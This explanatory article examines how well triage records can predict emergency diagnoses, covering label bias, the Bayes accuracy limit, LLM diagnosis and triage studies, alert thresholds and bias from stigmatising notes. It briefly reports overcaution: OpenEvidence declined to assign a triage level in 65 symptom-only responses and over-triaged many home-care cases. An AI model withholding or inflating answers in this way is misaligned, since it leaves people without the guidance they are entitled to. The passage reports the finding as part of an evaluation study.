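Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, and so are 50 of 1,000 older patients with fatigue and nausea. Staff test most of the patients with chest pain and find 45 of the 50 heart attacks. They test fewer of the second group and find 20. A model that fits these records perfectly will give patients with chest pain an average heart attack probability of 4.5% and the second group 2%, although the true figure is 5% for both. The 30 missed patients in the second group will have codes such as R53, the category for fatigue.

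Testing the model on more records from the same hospital would not reveal the error. The model predicts a rate of 2%, which matches the records, so it looks perfectly calibrated. A better model that predicted 5% would appear to overestimate the risk by a factor of 2.5. A larger training set would not help, because the added records would have the same gap.

The best-known study of such testing decisions is Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They built a model that estimated each patient's probability of a heart attack and looked for cases in which the physician's decision to test did not fit the estimated risk. A mismatch alone is weak evidence of a mistake, since a physician at the bedside may see something that the record lacks, so they also checked what happened to the patients afterwards.

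Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that physicians tested predictably low-risk patients who did not benefit, and failed to test predictably high-risk patients, some of whom later suffered serious harm, including death. If the physicians had been acting on better information, the untested patients should have done well.

The study also used a natural experiment. Physicians order tests more readily on some shifts than on others, and a patient's shift depends largely on when they fall ill, so similar patients have different chances of being tested. Comparing their outcomes gives evidence about testing even if the physician had information that the model lacked, and this comparison confirmed the study's findings.

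The physicians also gave too much weight to typical signs of a heart attack, such as chest pain. Likewise, in the invented example, disease goes unrecorded in the patients without the typical symptom. The study did not examine code predictors, but a model trained on heart attack codes from emergency records would learn the testing habits behind those codes. It would then be most likely to err on the patients whom physicians already tend to miss.

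### Diagnoses from the hospital stay

For admitted patients, researchers can replace the emergency code with the hospital's final diagnosis, which is better informed because it reflects days of tests. Johnson and colleagues gave each hospital stay an identifier that links an emergency visit in MIMIC-IV-ED to the separate hospital codes.

The change matters most for patients who leave the emergency department without a clear diagnosis. In *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department*, 100 of 686 patients admitted to internal medicine wards (14.6%) had only an unspecific diagnosis when they left the emergency department. For them, the hospital's later diagnosis may be the only one that names a disease.

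Hospital codes have faults too. They exist only for admitted patients, so they can't correct the label of someone like Martin, whom the physician sent home. Because of the inpatient rule, they record some suspected diseases as if they were confirmed. They can also include illnesses that began on the ward. US hospital claims mark conditions that were present on admission, but the marker also covers anything that began in the emergency department before the admission order. A condition that started six hours after triage can therefore count as present on admission, although no triage record could have contained it.

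### A later review of the whole record

Clinicians can also read the complete chart, including results that arrived after the patient left, and decide what the patient had. Two reviewers would normally do this separately, without seeing the model's prediction, and a third would settle disagreements.

Comparisons of this kind show that reliable codes can still be wrong. Peng and colleagues cite a study of Edmonton patients with suspected acute heart failure in which half of those without the condition, according to chart review, had the emergency code for it (a specificity of 50%). In another study they cite, only 15% of patients with high potassium and 7.5% of those with low sodium had the corresponding codes. Both conditions belong to category E87, one of the 50 that the 2023 model predicts. If coders at other hospitals miss them as often, most patients with these conditions have some other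 label.

A review can't recover the result of a test that nobody ordered. To find diagnoses missed this way, researchers need to follow patients over the next few weeks and look for return visits, admissions to other hospitals and deaths. They must also decide how to define each diagnosis. In the lecture slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer calls what counts as a heart attack "a data question". A blood test, an electrocardiogram and a billing code would each identify a somewhat different group of patients.

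### Choosing a label for each use

The right label depends on what the hospital wants the prediction for.

| Use | Suitable label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting workload | Emergency code, symptoms included | Reflects local coding habits |
| Choosing a treatment area or specialist | Hospital diagnosis if admitted, emergency code if not | Mixes two sets of coding rules |
| Showing physicians a list of likely diagnoses | Every confirmed diagnosis from the visit or hospital stay, in any position | Leaves out diseases that nobody tested for |
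| Prompting tests for a dangerous diagnosis | Review of the whole record, plus outcomes over the following weeks | Slow and expensive |

A symptom code is often good enough for predicting workload, because a patient with unexplained chest pain needs an electrocardiogram and blood tests whatever the final diagnosis. Emergency codes are unsuitable for heart attack warnings because they are wrong for the patients who matter most, those whose heart attacks the department missed.

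Reviewing hundreds of thousands of training records would be too expensive, but a hospital could train on codes and test on a smaller reviewed set. A purely random test set would contain too few cases of rare conditions. If heart attacks make up 0.2% of visits, 500 random charts would contain about one. Reviewers would have to include extra patients from groups where heart attacks are likely, such as those who came back within days, and then weight the results to match the ordinary mix of patients. They would also need some charts from patients who seemed to be low-risk, because diagnoses can be missed in that group too.

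## How much can triage information reveal about the diagnosis?

A model can't tell apart two patients whose triage records are the same. If one is having a heart attack and the other has strained a muscle, the model predicts the same diagnosis for both and is wrong about at least one. This limits accuracy, and better labels, more training data or a larger network can't raise the limit.

### The best possible accuracy

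For any triage record *x*, a model does best by naming the code that patients with that record receive most often. It is then right for exactly the share of those patients who have that code. The average of these shares over all patients is the highest accuracy that any model can reach:

best accuracy = Σ *p*(*x*) × max *p*(*y* | *x*), summed over all records *x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of patients who arrive with record *x*, and max *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the most likely code given that record. One minus the ceiling is the Bayes error, which *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (Frigyik and Gupta, 2011) defines for any number of classes. The probabilities are for recorded codes, so the ceiling already accounts for coders disagreeing about the same chart.

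Suppose that 100 patients arrive with the complaint "chest pain" and the same normal vital signs. The numbers are invented.

| Recorded code | Patients |
|---|---|
| R07 chest pain | 70 |
| K21 acid reflux | 12 |
| M94 cartilage disorders, such as inflamed rib joints | 8 |
| F41 anxiety | 6 |
| I21 heart attack | 4 |

A model that always predicts R07 is right for 70 patients, and no other policy does better on average. Assigning the five codes at random in the proportions above would be right for about 52 (0.70² + 0.12² + 0.08² + 0.06² + 0.04² = 0.516). Predicting a heart attack for ten patients picked at random and R07 for the rest would be right for about 63. Choosing the most accurate model therefore means choosing one that never predicts a heart attack and misses all four, even though it has learned everything the records contain.

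The 4% is roughly realistic. In CDC's 2022 estimates, heart attacks would make up only 4.5% of chest pain visits even if every heart attack patient had come in with chest pain.

The model's probabilities are more useful here than its single answer. A well-calibrated model would give each of the 100 patients a 4% probability of heart attack, and staff could act on that. Whether they should depends on how they weigh missed heart attacks against false alarms. If a missed heart attack is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, and we ignore mistakes among the other codes, answering R07 for everyone does 4*c* units of harm and answering I21 for everyone does 96. Answering I21 for everyone is therefore better when *c* is above 24, even though it is only 4% accurate.

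### What one more answer can add

Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) point out in *ELICITED* that the urgency of a complaint depends on details such as when it began, how it has changed and which medicines the patient takes. Nurses learn much of this by asking.

Suppose the nurse asks all 100 invented patients whether the pain came on with effort and spread to an arm. Ten say yes, and of these, five later receive R07, three I21 and two something else. Of the 90 who say no, 65 receive R07, one I21 and 24 something else. R07 is still the most likely code in both groups, so the best possible accuracy is still 70%. But the probability of a heart attack, which was 4% before the question, is now 30% in the first group and about 1% in the second. That difference would matter a great deal to a nurse deciding who gets an electrocardiogram first.

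If an electrocardiogram clearly shows a heart attack in three of the four patients who are having one, I21 becomes the most likely code for those three, and the ceiling rises to 73%.

Extra information never lowers the highest achievable accuracy, and it raises it only when it changes the most likely code for at least one patient. Accuracy can therefore understate how useful an input is. In Boughorbel and colleagues' experiment, for example, the eight numbers may have helped to rank dangerous diagnoses more than the gain in recall suggests, since AUC rose most for sepsis.

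Nobody can calculate the ceiling for real patients, because the true probabilities are unknown. A model's score on new patients gives a lower bound on that ceiling but not an upper bound, since a better model might score higher.

### How far vital signs separate patients

A vital sign's average can differ between two groups of patients even when their values overlap a great deal. Suppose two equally common conditions have average heart rates of 90 and 100, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. If both groups follow bell curves, the best possible cutoff misclassifies 37% of patients. Real measurements needn't follow bell curves, and Frigyik and Gupta show that other distributions with the same averages and spreads can raise the error of the best possible rule to 45%, compared with 50% for guessing. If only the averages are known, the two groups might not be separable at all.

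Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden (2026), in *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage*, measured how much performance models lose when they have little more than vital signs, as might happen in a mass casualty incident (MCI), where responders have little equipment. They used data from the first hour of 10,000 adults' first emergency visits in the Boston data. One set of models received all the available information, including age, complaint, acuity level and early blood tests, while the other received only vital signs, a rating of how alert the patient was, and indicators of breathing problems and oxygen support.

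The models predicted death in hospital, not a diagnosis. The best AUC was 0.809 with the full data and 0.755 with the smaller set. Average precision, which summarises how often the patients flagged as high-risk do die, fell more sharply, from 0.382 to 0.296 for the same type of model. Random guessing would score about 0.12, because 12.1% of these patients died. That death rate is far higher than in an ordinary waiting room, and 45% of them went to intensive care within a day, so the results come from very sick patients.

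In the paper's tests of smaller sets of data, leaving out any one vital sign cut the AUC of the strongest type of model from 0.750 to between 0.586 and 0.599, while breathing rate alone scored 0.602. The paper describes the loss from removing data as modest and gradual, but these results don't look gradual. The most likely explanation is that the smaller sets also lacked the alertness rating and the oxygen support indicators, which ranked among the strongest predictors in a separate analysis. If so, the plain vital signs give an AUC of only about 0.60 for this outcome. MIMIC's triage table has the plain vital signs without alertness or oxygen support, and a faulty oxygen reading would make those vital signs even less predictive.

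*LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman, 2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, appeared to show the opposite. The best model scored 0.79 with field data and 0.73 with hospital data, and the researchers suspected that noisy laboratory values caused the drop. That study covered only 64 patients, about 20 of them in the test set, so the larger study is more reliable.

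Measurements seem to matter more when a model has to judge urgency from a brief description. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined OpenEvidence, a chatbot for physicians that searches medical sources before it answers. Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, with and without objective clinical data. The researchers varied details such as the patient's demographics to produce 960 prompts.

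When the chatbot was given objective data, its undertriage of emergencies in the clear-cut cases fell from 25% to zero. Overtriage of patients who could safely have stayed at home fell from 78.7% to 57.8%. The chatbot declined to choose a triage level in 65 of the 960 responses. All 65 were to prompts that described only symptoms, and the right answer was home care or a routine appointment.

These were written cases, and 960 variations on 30 scenarios provide much less evidence than 960 patients would. An author who adds a blood pressure reading to an emergency scenario will probably choose one that points to an emergency, but Martin's first tests were nearly normal during his heart attack. The drop to 0% therefore probably overstates how much measurements help with real patients. Gaber and colleagues used cases from real records and found that vital signs added almost nothing to a full history,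 though they scored diagnoses, not urgency.

### The o1 study

The strongest evidence that early records can reveal the diagnosis comes from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 30, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced internal medicine physicians on 76 emergency patients there.

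For each patient, the model and the physicians saw the record as it stood at three stages: triage, assessment by the emergency physician, and admission. At each stage they listed up to five possible diagnoses. The researchers took care with the grading:

1. Two other physicians read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. This avoids the problems of emergency codes, which often record only a symptom.
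2. Software turned every list into the same format and spelled out abbreviations, so that style wouldn't reveal the source. An emergency physician checked 100 lists and found one error.
3. The same two graders scored each list from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written it. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

The lists were disguised well enough that, when asked whether a list came from a person or an AI model, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

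| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 of the 76 patients (67.1%), and the two physicians were right for 42 and 38. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission. With so few patients, chance could move o1's score by about ten percentage points either way. The grading was also partly subjective, since the graders' scores matched on only 54% of the lists.

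Both o1 and the two physicians did better as the record grew. By admission, o1 was right for 11 more patients than at triage, and the physicians for 18 and 15 more. These gains roughly indicate how much the diagnosis depends on information that doesn't exist at triage.

The preprint of the same study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), included 79 patients and reported slightly lower scores. At triage, o1 scored 65.8% and the physicians scored 54.4% and 48.1%.

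### Why 67% is not the accuracy of a code predictor

A list of five codes has a higher maximum accuracy than a single code, because the chance that it includes the right one is the sum of the patient's five highest probabilities. In the invented group, a list of the three most likely codes would be right for 90 of the 100 patients and would still leave out heart attack. A list of all five codes would be right for everyone, even though the records can't be used to tell which patient has which condition.

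Another experiment in the same paper shows the size of this effect. On 143 published teaching cases, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, included the correct diagnosis in its list 78% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time.

The triage record also contained more information than the one Boughorbel and colleagues used. According to the preprint, it included age, sex, means of arrival, the triage nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis, which is an early guess at the diagnosis. The researchers didn't test the model without the note and the presumptive diagnosis, so we don't know how much of the 67.1% came from them.

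The researchers chose patients at random, but only from those admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. That excludes Ruth and Martin, who both went home, and a patient with a broken wrist. Patients who need admission are more likely to have a disease that somebody eventually names, but the sample also leaves out easy cases such as sprains and cuts, so it isn't clear whether the model would score higher or lower on all emergency patients.

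The result shows that, for these patients, a record of this kind contains enough information to put the right diagnosis on a short list at least two-thirds of the time. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so newer models may raise this lower bound.

### Reactions to the study

Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objects in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that the study behind many headlines about AI beating emergency doctors didn't include any emergency doctors. It compared o1 with two internists, who rarely have to work from a triage record, and o1's clear lead disappeared at admission, when internists normally take over.

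Panthagani's second objection is to the scoring. An emergency physician's first concern is whether the patient has something deadly, so a list of five diagnoses for chest pain will favour dangerous conditions over common ones. It might contain heart attack, a torn aorta, a clot in the lung, a collapsed lung and a ruptured oesophagus. That list would include the correct diagnosis for only four of the 100 invented patients, even though it would be sensible for ruling out deadly conditions. She would instead measure how often a tool misses deadly diagnoses.

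The paper's limited evidence on this point comes from 18 teaching cases, not from the 76 patients. Given only the opening triage information, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that physicians had marked as ones not to miss. This was not significantly better than the results for GPT-4, senior physicians or trainees.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* collected comments from five researchers. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary, with blinded comparisons on real cases. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey stressed that the task was to write a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepted that the gap at triage was genuine but noted that the paper doesn't analyse where the model fails, or for whom. Its errors could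 be concentrated among older patients, people who don't speak English, or those with unusual symptoms. With 25 wrong answers at triage, the study was too small to show this.

Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, describes the result as a check that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data. He adds that this doesn't mean deploying the models would improve care (interview in Narang, 2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*).

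### Judging urgency during the conversation

In the o1 study, a nurse had already questioned the patient and written down what mattered. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier stage in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. They had six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, assign acuity levels during the conversation between nurse and patient.

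The triage conversations were all simulated because privacy rules prevent researchers from obtaining real ones. Language models generated 425 from MIMIC records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Each model tested gave a triage level after the first four turns, which cover the chief complaint, and again at four later points up to the end.

The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the recorded level and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each error by the square of its size, so mistaking level 1 for level 3 counts four times as much as mistaking it for level 2.

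The models scored between 0.592 and 0.701 when they read the completed record. Every model did worse when it followed the conversation, and scores hardly changed after the first four turns. Removing those turns changed the scores, but removing later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. In effect, the models chose a level based on the complaint and kept it. Extended reasoning didn't fix this, and majority voting didn't help because the models agreed with one another more than with the correct answer.

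In a further test on 50 of the generated conversations, the models and three expert clinicians could choose when to commit to a level. The clinicians tended to wait for later turns and scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. Most of the models committed earlier, and the best of them scored 0.295.

Even with the opening turns removed, two of the models identified more warning signs in the urgent cases than in the minor ones, so they were detecting the later information. But as the conversation added evidence, the probability of the correct level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect.

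The comparison with clinicians probably exaggerates the gap. Scores near 0.9 are surprisingly high for triage, given the studies in which nurses chose the right level 59% of the time, although the two measures differ. The generated conversations may describe the case more clearly than real patients do. They also included similar numbers of patients at every level, whereas few real patients are at level 1. The lack of improvement is better supported, because it also appeared in the 50 conversations that clinicians wrote.

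The later turns did contain usable information. Zhu and colleagues simulated 4,041 triage interviews from MIMIC records and gave the accumulating facts to logistic regression, a simple statistical model. At the start, the model's probabilities were spread almost evenly over the five levels. After ten rounds of question and answer, it was about as uncertain as an even choice among three levels, and it predicted the recorded level for 59% of patients. Always guessing the most common level would have been right for 42%. Some of the conversations in the other study came from this same simulator, so the language models' failure to improve is better explained by their own limitations than by a lack of information in what patients tell nurses.

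### Reading a record and following a conversation

In the Boston study a model given triage data beat physicians, while in the study by Srirag and colleagues the best model was far behind clinicians. The main difference between the studies is who organised the information. In the Boston study a nurse had chosen the questions, discarded what was irrelevant, and recorded an acuity level and a note. Srirag and colleagues gave their models the raw exchange, and the same models did much better when they read a completed record. This fits Rodman's own comment to Narang that language models are "really good at integrating information that a physician curates from other sources".

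The tasks also differed. Fixating early on the complaint does less damage when predicting five diagnoses than when predicting a single acuity level, because the list can include several possibilities. The Boston patients had also all been admitted, while the conversations covered every level of urgency.

A third result shows how much the scoring matters. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study that gave 21 language models the information from 29 published cases in steps. Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the facts. Early on, with little more than age, sex and symptoms, every model failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. This was a stricter test than the one in the o1 study, where a list only had to contain the final diagnosis or something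 close to it. The models also had no nurse's note at this early stage.

A code predictor reads a completed triage record, so its task is closer to o1's than to that of the models that followed a conversation. But the 2023 model had only the complaint and eight numbers, which leave out most of what a nurse learns by asking. Adding the nurse's note is probably the simplest way to raise the maximum achievable accuracy. The prediction would then have to wait until the nurse had written the note, and it would depend on which questions the nurse asked. If an automated system interviewed patients and passed the transcript to the predictor, the results from the simulated conversations would be the more relevant warning.

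## Which errors would the model make, and for whom?

Accuracy weights every wrong code equally, although some do no harm and others could contribute to a death. A hospital needs to know which codes the model confuses and whether dangerous errors are more common in some groups of patients.

### Wrong codes and their consequences

Each row of this table is an invented error.

| Error | Recorded code | Predicted code | Likely effect if staff rely on it |
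|---|---|---|---|
| A similar illness that needs the same care | J20 acute bronchitis | J06 upper respiratory infection | Almost none |
| A symptom in place of a dangerous disease | I63 stroke | R42 dizziness | Stroke treatment starts late or not at all |
| A dangerous disease that the patient doesn't have | K21 acid reflux | I21 heart attack | Extra tests, and a longer wait for someone else |
| Any code, when the disease is not on the model's list | I71 torn aorta | R07 chest pain | Nobody looks for the tear |

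Confusing bronchitis with other respiratory infections could lower a model's accuracy a good deal, because both are common. *Most Frequent Reasons for Emergency Department Visits, 2018* (Weiss and Jiang, 2021) reports that among US emergency patients who went home that year, about 5.9 million had an upper respiratory infection as their first diagnosis and 1.9 million had acute bronchitis. Missing one stroke per thousand visits would lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

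One remedy is to score dangerous diagnoses separately. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a test of language models on emergency chest-pain cases, reports a dangerous-miss rate for only those patients whose main diagnosis was a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a torn aorta, a collapsed lung or fluid compressing the heart. The researchers chose to leave out unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but its muscle has not yet died, because its immediate risk is lower and no test confirms it. They also left out a ruptured oesophagus because only four patients had one.

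### Diseases outside the list

Boughorbel and colleagues' model can predict only the 50 most frequent categories. Their paper names 11 of them, so readers have to estimate whether another disease is included from how common it is. The roughly 120,000 visits average 2,400 per category, and the smallest category must have fewer, perhaps several hundred.

Aortic dissection (a torn aorta) is far too rare to reach the list. Alter, Eskin and Allegra (2015), in *Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection in Emergency Department Patients is Rare*, counted 782 cases in 9.5 million visits to 33 emergency departments in New York and New Jersey, or one in 12,200. At that rate, 120,000 visits would include about ten cases. University hospitals see more. *Incidence of acute type A aortic dissection in emergency departments* found 12.4 cases per 100,000 patients at university hospitals in Berlin, counting only tears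 in the part of the aorta nearest the heart. That rate would still give only about 53 cases in all 425,000 stays in MIMIC-IV-ED. The category I71 also includes aortic aneurysms, but it would need many times more aneurysms than dissections to reach the list.

Bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, is about as rare. It affects 2.6 to 6 in 100,000 US adults a year, according to *Clinical, Paraclinical, and Antimicrobial Resistance Features of Community-Acquired Acute Bacterial Meningitis*. Weiss and Jiang's figures give 439 emergency visits per 1,000 people a year. If each patient with meningitis makes one visit, meningitis accounts for roughly one visit in 7,000 to 17,000, or 7 to 16 in 120,000.

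The estimate for ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding, is less direct. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Emergency Department Visits by Pregnant People* counts 30.5 million visits by pregnant patients among 1.5 billion US emergency visits between 2010 and 2020. That is 2%, although the paper gives the share as 3.0%. At 2%, 120,000 visits would include about 2,400 by pregnant patients, roughly the size of one average category. Ectopic pregnancy would have to account for one in five of those to reach even 500 visits, so it is almost certainly missing from the list too.

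The model can't be right for patients with these three diseases. It would probably predict R07 (chest pain) for the dissection, R10 (abdominal pain) for the ectopic pregnancy and R51 (headache) or R50 (fever) for the meningitis, if those codes are on the list. It might also predict one of these codes with high confidence.

Even heart attack (I21) may be missing from the list. It is not among the 11 named categories, and at the national rate of about 0.24% of visits, 120,000 visits would include only about 290 heart attacks. Ruth's invented prediction gave it 5%, but a real model with this list might not have been able to predict it.

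Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues trained their model on a longer list of 1,428 codes. It predicts each one separately, so one patient can have high probabilities for several diseases or for none. But they too kept only codes with enough examples, which can exclude rare diseases. Alter and colleagues calculate that collecting 100 dissections would take about 1.2 million emergency visits, nearly three times the number in MIMIC-IV-ED.

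### Why training favours common codes

The model can still be bad at predicting a dangerous disease on the list if the disease is rare. Cross-entropy counts every training visit equally, so a small improvement on a common code can lower the total penalty more than a large improvement on a rare one.

Suppose the training data contain 8,000 visits coded R07 (chest pain) and 100 coded I21 (heart attack). Raising the probability the network assigns to the recorded code from 0.50 to 0.55 for the chest-pain visits lowers the total penalty by 8,000 × ln(0.55/0.50), or about 760. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.50 for the heart attacks lowers the penalty by only 100 × ln(0.50/0.05), or about 230. If the network can't do both, training will produce the first improvement, although the second would matter much more to patients.

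*An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) trained several types of model on MIMIC-IV-ED and measured macro F1 as the data became more unbalanced. Scores for primary diagnosis fell the most, probably because it has many rare labels. Grouping diagnoses into broader ICD categories made the scores more stable.

Developers sometimes correct for rare codes by multiplying their penalties in training. With a weight of 25 on I21, the 100 invented patients with chest pain, four of whom had a heart attack, would each get a heart-attack probability of about 51% instead of the correct 4%, because heart attack would have a weight of 25 × 0.04 = 1.00 against 0.96 for all other codes. The model would then predict heart attack for all 100. That might be the right decision, but a physician could not use the 51% as a probability. It is usually better to keep the correct 4% and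 change the rule for acting on it.

### When should a small probability raise an alert?

Suppose the model gives a patient probability *p* of having a heart attack. If the software alerts staff, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, at a cost of *C*_false. If it stays silent, it misses a heart attack with probability *p*, at a cost of *C*_miss. An alert has the lower expected cost when *p* × *C*_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, which rearranges to

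*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

The threshold makes a large difference for the 100 invented patients whose nurse asked about pain on effort that spread to an arm. After the question, ten had a 30% probability of a heart attack and the other 90 had about 1.1%. A threshold of 1% triggers an alert for all 100. A threshold of 2%, which implies that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alert, triggers one for only the ten, so staff get no warning about one of the four heart attacks.

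The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alert leads to. An electrocardiogram is quick and harmless. Confirming a dissection takes a CT scan with injected dye, which Alter and colleagues note can cause kidney failure or an allergic reaction. The scan also adds radiation and lengthens the stay. They found one dissection for every 980 patients with chest pain not caused by injury. Scanning all of them would make sense only if a missed dissection were about 980 times as bad as a needless scan. A hospital could reasonably use a 1% threshold for an electrocardiogram and a higher one for a scan.

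Many triage tools give a recommendation without a probability, so users cannot see the threshold behind it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate that threshold. The researchers asked a language model how likely a described patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to recommend it. They compared the answers over many cases to find the relative weight of missed emergencies and false alarms that best explains the model's recommendations. A hospital could use this method to check whether a tool gives misses the same weight as its own clinicians do.

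### What emergency departments already miss

The diseases clinicians miss most are a good starting point for deciding which alerts are worth having. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, 2022), a review of 279 studies for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), is the main source on this. It estimated that 5.7% of emergency patients receive an incorrect diagnosis, 2.0% are harmed as a result, and 0.3%, or about one in 350, die or are permanently disabled.

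The review's five largest sources of serious harm were stroke, heart attack, aortic aneurysm and dissection, spinal cord compression or injury, and blood clots in the veins or lungs. HealthDay's *Diagnostic Accuracy High in Emergency Departments* reports that the review's error rates ranged from 1.5% for heart attack to 56% for spinal abscess, a pocket of infection beside the spinal cord. Heart attack ranks second for harm despite having the lowest error rate, partly because so many people have one.

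A group of emergency medicine organisations objected in a letter that the AHRQ report drew "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous conclusions" (quoted in Springston, *Several Groups ‘Deeply Concerned’ About AHRQ’s ED Diagnostics Report*). Patient Safety Solutions' *Diagnostic Errors in the ED* (2023) describes two common criticisms, that some data came from Europe and Canada and that the report unfairly targets emergency physicians. It adds that the report found error rates in hospital wards and primary care similar to those in emergency departments.

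The criticism of the headline numbers is fair, because the overall rates come from three studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland with 1,758 patients in total. At a rate of 0.3%, about five of those patients would have been seriously harmed, so the review's estimate of 371,000 serious harms a year in the US has a range of 142,000 to 909,000. The comparisons between diseases, which a hospital needs when choosing alerts, draw on many more studies.

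### How much of this shows at triage?

Clinicians tend to miss diseases that look like something else, and a triage record often contains only the misleading symptoms. According to HealthDay, the odds that clinicians miss a stroke are 14 times higher when the patient has dizziness than when the patient has trouble moving. If they missed 4% of strokes that cause trouble moving, they would miss about 37% of those that cause dizziness. A model given "dizziness" has the same difficulty, and training it with cross-entropy would lead it to predict R42, the code for dizziness.

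Aortic dissection is even harder to predict from triage data. *Screening, Evaluation, and Early Management of Acute Aortic Dissection in the ED* lists three classic features: sudden or tearing pain, a difference in blood pressure, and a widened shadow on a chest radiograph. Only a quarter of patients with dissection have all three, and one in 25 has none. The MIMIC triage table has one blood pressure reading and no radiograph, so a classic feature could appear only in the nurse's few words about the pain. About 6% of patients with dissection have no pain.

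Tests done later can also mislead physicians. *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome* examined 630,275 emergency visits in southern Sweden and identified 98 patients with a dissection or a closely related condition. Emergency staff missed 16 of them, and in most of these cases they admitted the patient without the right scan. Electrocardiogram changes that suggest a heart attack appeared in 43% of the missed patients and 15% of the others.

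A code predictor that predicted I21 for such a patient would support the physician's mistake. Heart attack patients receive drugs that prevent clotting, and *Related factors affecting misdiagnosis of aortic dissection* explains that these drugs increase the risk of bleeding when the patient needs emergency surgery on the aorta. Predicting the wrong dangerous disease can therefore be worse than predicting a symptom code.

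A small experiment on related tools suggests that naming the disease and judging its urgency are partly separate abilities. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested two AI triage tools designed for patients on four simulated cases each of stroke, heart attack and a clot in the lung, running each case 20 times.

| Disease | First tool named it first | Second tool named it first |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 63 of 80 | 47 of 80 |
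| Heart attack | 58 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Clot in the lung | 44 of 80 | 21 of 80 |

Some of the second tool's misses were vague descriptions rather than wrong diagnoses. Both tools were also tested on five cases of thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare and dangerous clotting disorder. The first named it in only 6 of 100 outputs and the second never did, but both usually gave the correct urgency level in three of the five cases. A model that predicts urgency can be right about a patient whose disease was not in its training data, but a model that predicts codes from a fixed list can't help in this way.

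### The same threshold can treat patients unequally

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are right for every group of patients. In the invented example of selective labels, two groups each had a true heart-attack rate of 5%, but a model trained on recorded codes estimated the risk at 4.5% for patients with chest pain and 2% for older patients with fatigue and nausea. With a threshold of 3%, the software would raise alerts for the first group but not the second, even though nobody had programmed it to treat older patients differently.

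Unequal errors can also come from what staff write about a patient. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (October 2026) describes an experiment by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They used records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of MIMIC, to pair patients who had looked equally ill on arrival but only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source language models chose which patient in each pair should go first. With neutral records, all three did well above chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated.

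The researchers then added details to the records and counted harmful switches, where the choice moved away from the patient who got worse. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent emergency visitor caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording caused more harmful switches than neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

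A strength of the design is that the researchers judged each choice by what later happened to the patients, so they could identify harmful switches as mistakes and not just changes. The wording results are harder to interpret. The neutral phrase "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" was paired with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These describe different medical situations, so part of the gap may reflect the facts and not the tone. The models also compared two patients at a time, whereas a nurse has a full waiting room to prioritize.

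Boughorbel and colleagues' model would be less exposed to this problem because its only inputs are the complaint and eight numbers. A version that also used the nurse's note would receive these labels as input, and if physicians order fewer tests for frequent visitors, it would learn to predict fewer diseases for them.

### Race, income and sex

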